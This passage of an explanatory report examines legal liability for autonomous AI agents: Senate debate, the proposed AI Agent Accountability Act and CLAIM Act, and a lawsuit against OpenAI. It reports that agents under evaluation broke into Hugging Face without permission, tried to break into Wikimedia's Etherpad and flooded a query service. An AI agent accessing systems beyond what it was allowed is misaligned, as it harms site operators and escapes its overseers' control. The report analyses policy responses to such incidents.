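Greig reported that members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable, but agreement was not broad. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans stayed closer to President Trump's position and stressed competition with China. Democrats concentrated on mandatory safety standards and reviews. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought voluntary commitments would not be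 enough.

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they planned to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they already had. It would amend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives its main terms:

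- The operator of an agent would face criminal and civil liability after knowingly letting it cause hacking damage recklessly.
- The developer would face the same liability if it knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.
- The US attorney general and those of the states could bring cases.

OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It was testing how well they could hack, so it knew that they could. A case under the bill would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable. Anthropic built the model behind TomWikiAssist, but Jacobs ran the agent.

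The bill would cover little of what Wikimedia reported. The attempts to break into Etherpad look like attempted hacking, but test edits on a sandbox page and ordinary queries to a public service don't, even if there are too many queries.

A week after the hearing, Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Wikimedia is such a third party when it has no agreement with the developer whose agent visits its sites.

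### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

A court in San Francisco may have to consider some of these questions before Congress does. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the breach at Hugging Face. It seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other organisations' computers without permission, but no damages. OpenAI called the breach serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

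Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the legal argument. California's computer crime law prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access. Under another California law, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in their defence that it acted by itself, so OpenAI could not use that defence for its agents.

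But LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", so losing one defence doesn't decide the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's own account gives this some support, since a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff let the evaluation continue. It is less clear that a general warning amounts to knowing about a break-in twelve days later.

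The same requirement would be a problem for Wikimedia if it sued over the query service outage of 7 May, which came before any of the warning signs that OpenAI has described. It would be easier to show that OpenAI knew of the risk in July, after its staff had apparently visited DseWiki.

LASST's proposed order might help Wikimedia against another attempt on Etherpad. It would help less with heavy traffic, because Wikimedia allows everyone to read its pages and query its data.

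### Liability when nobody intended the act

Nobody at OpenAI told the 700 agents to break into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that this makes criminal law awkward to apply, because hacking laws often require proof of intent and lawmakers wrote them with human offenders in mind.

Civil law is more flexible. Ohm thinks people could already sue for negligence or over a defective product, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. He would still prefer a new law to years of "confusing case law". He proposed letting people sue AI developers and operators under the federal hacking law. He recommended strict liability for the worst cases, meaning a company would pay for the damage even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

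The best argument for strict liability is that somebody has to bear the loss. An agent can do the same damage to a website whether or not the company running it was careful, so a rule that excuses careful companies makes the website pay. The company chose to run the agent and hopes to profit from it. Only the company can improve the agent's controls, and it will have more reason to do so if it pays for failures. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove what happened inside the company, which Wikimedia would have found very difficult.

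On the day of Deckelmann's statement, Altman gave the opposing view in a Politico interview that Greig quotes. He argued that AI's benefits make it worth putting up with "some bad things happening". That could be a good reason to allow the technology, but it gives Wikimedia's donors little reason to pay for its accidents.

Senators who opposed tighter rules were more worried about China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", said the Republican Joni Ernst. A company can pay for the damage its agents cause without pausing development, though liability could still slow development if the possible damages were very large or hard to predict. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it unlikely that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

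A more practical objection is that liability could discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI is spending heavily to find out what its agents did, and everyone it notifies learns that they may have grounds to sue. A company that kept no records and sent no notices might be safer in court, and Kim was already worried that many incidents may never become public. This is a good reason to combine liability with a duty to report, and perhaps to treat companies more leniently if they come forward.

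Prison is harder to justify than compensation when nobody chose the act. Murphy said that executives could face jail if their products cause damage. The bill limits this by requiring knowledge or a failure to take reasonable precautions, but such a failure can be mere carelessness, a low standard for a criminal conviction.

Even a strong liability law might do little for the people Deckelmann was most worried about. Ohm would reserve strict liability for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. An agent that fills a wiki with notes causes none of these. If the wiki's operator spent 40 hours cleaning up, at $50 an hour, the loss would be $2,000. That would barely cover a lawyer's review of the server logs, and the operator would first have to find out whom to sue.
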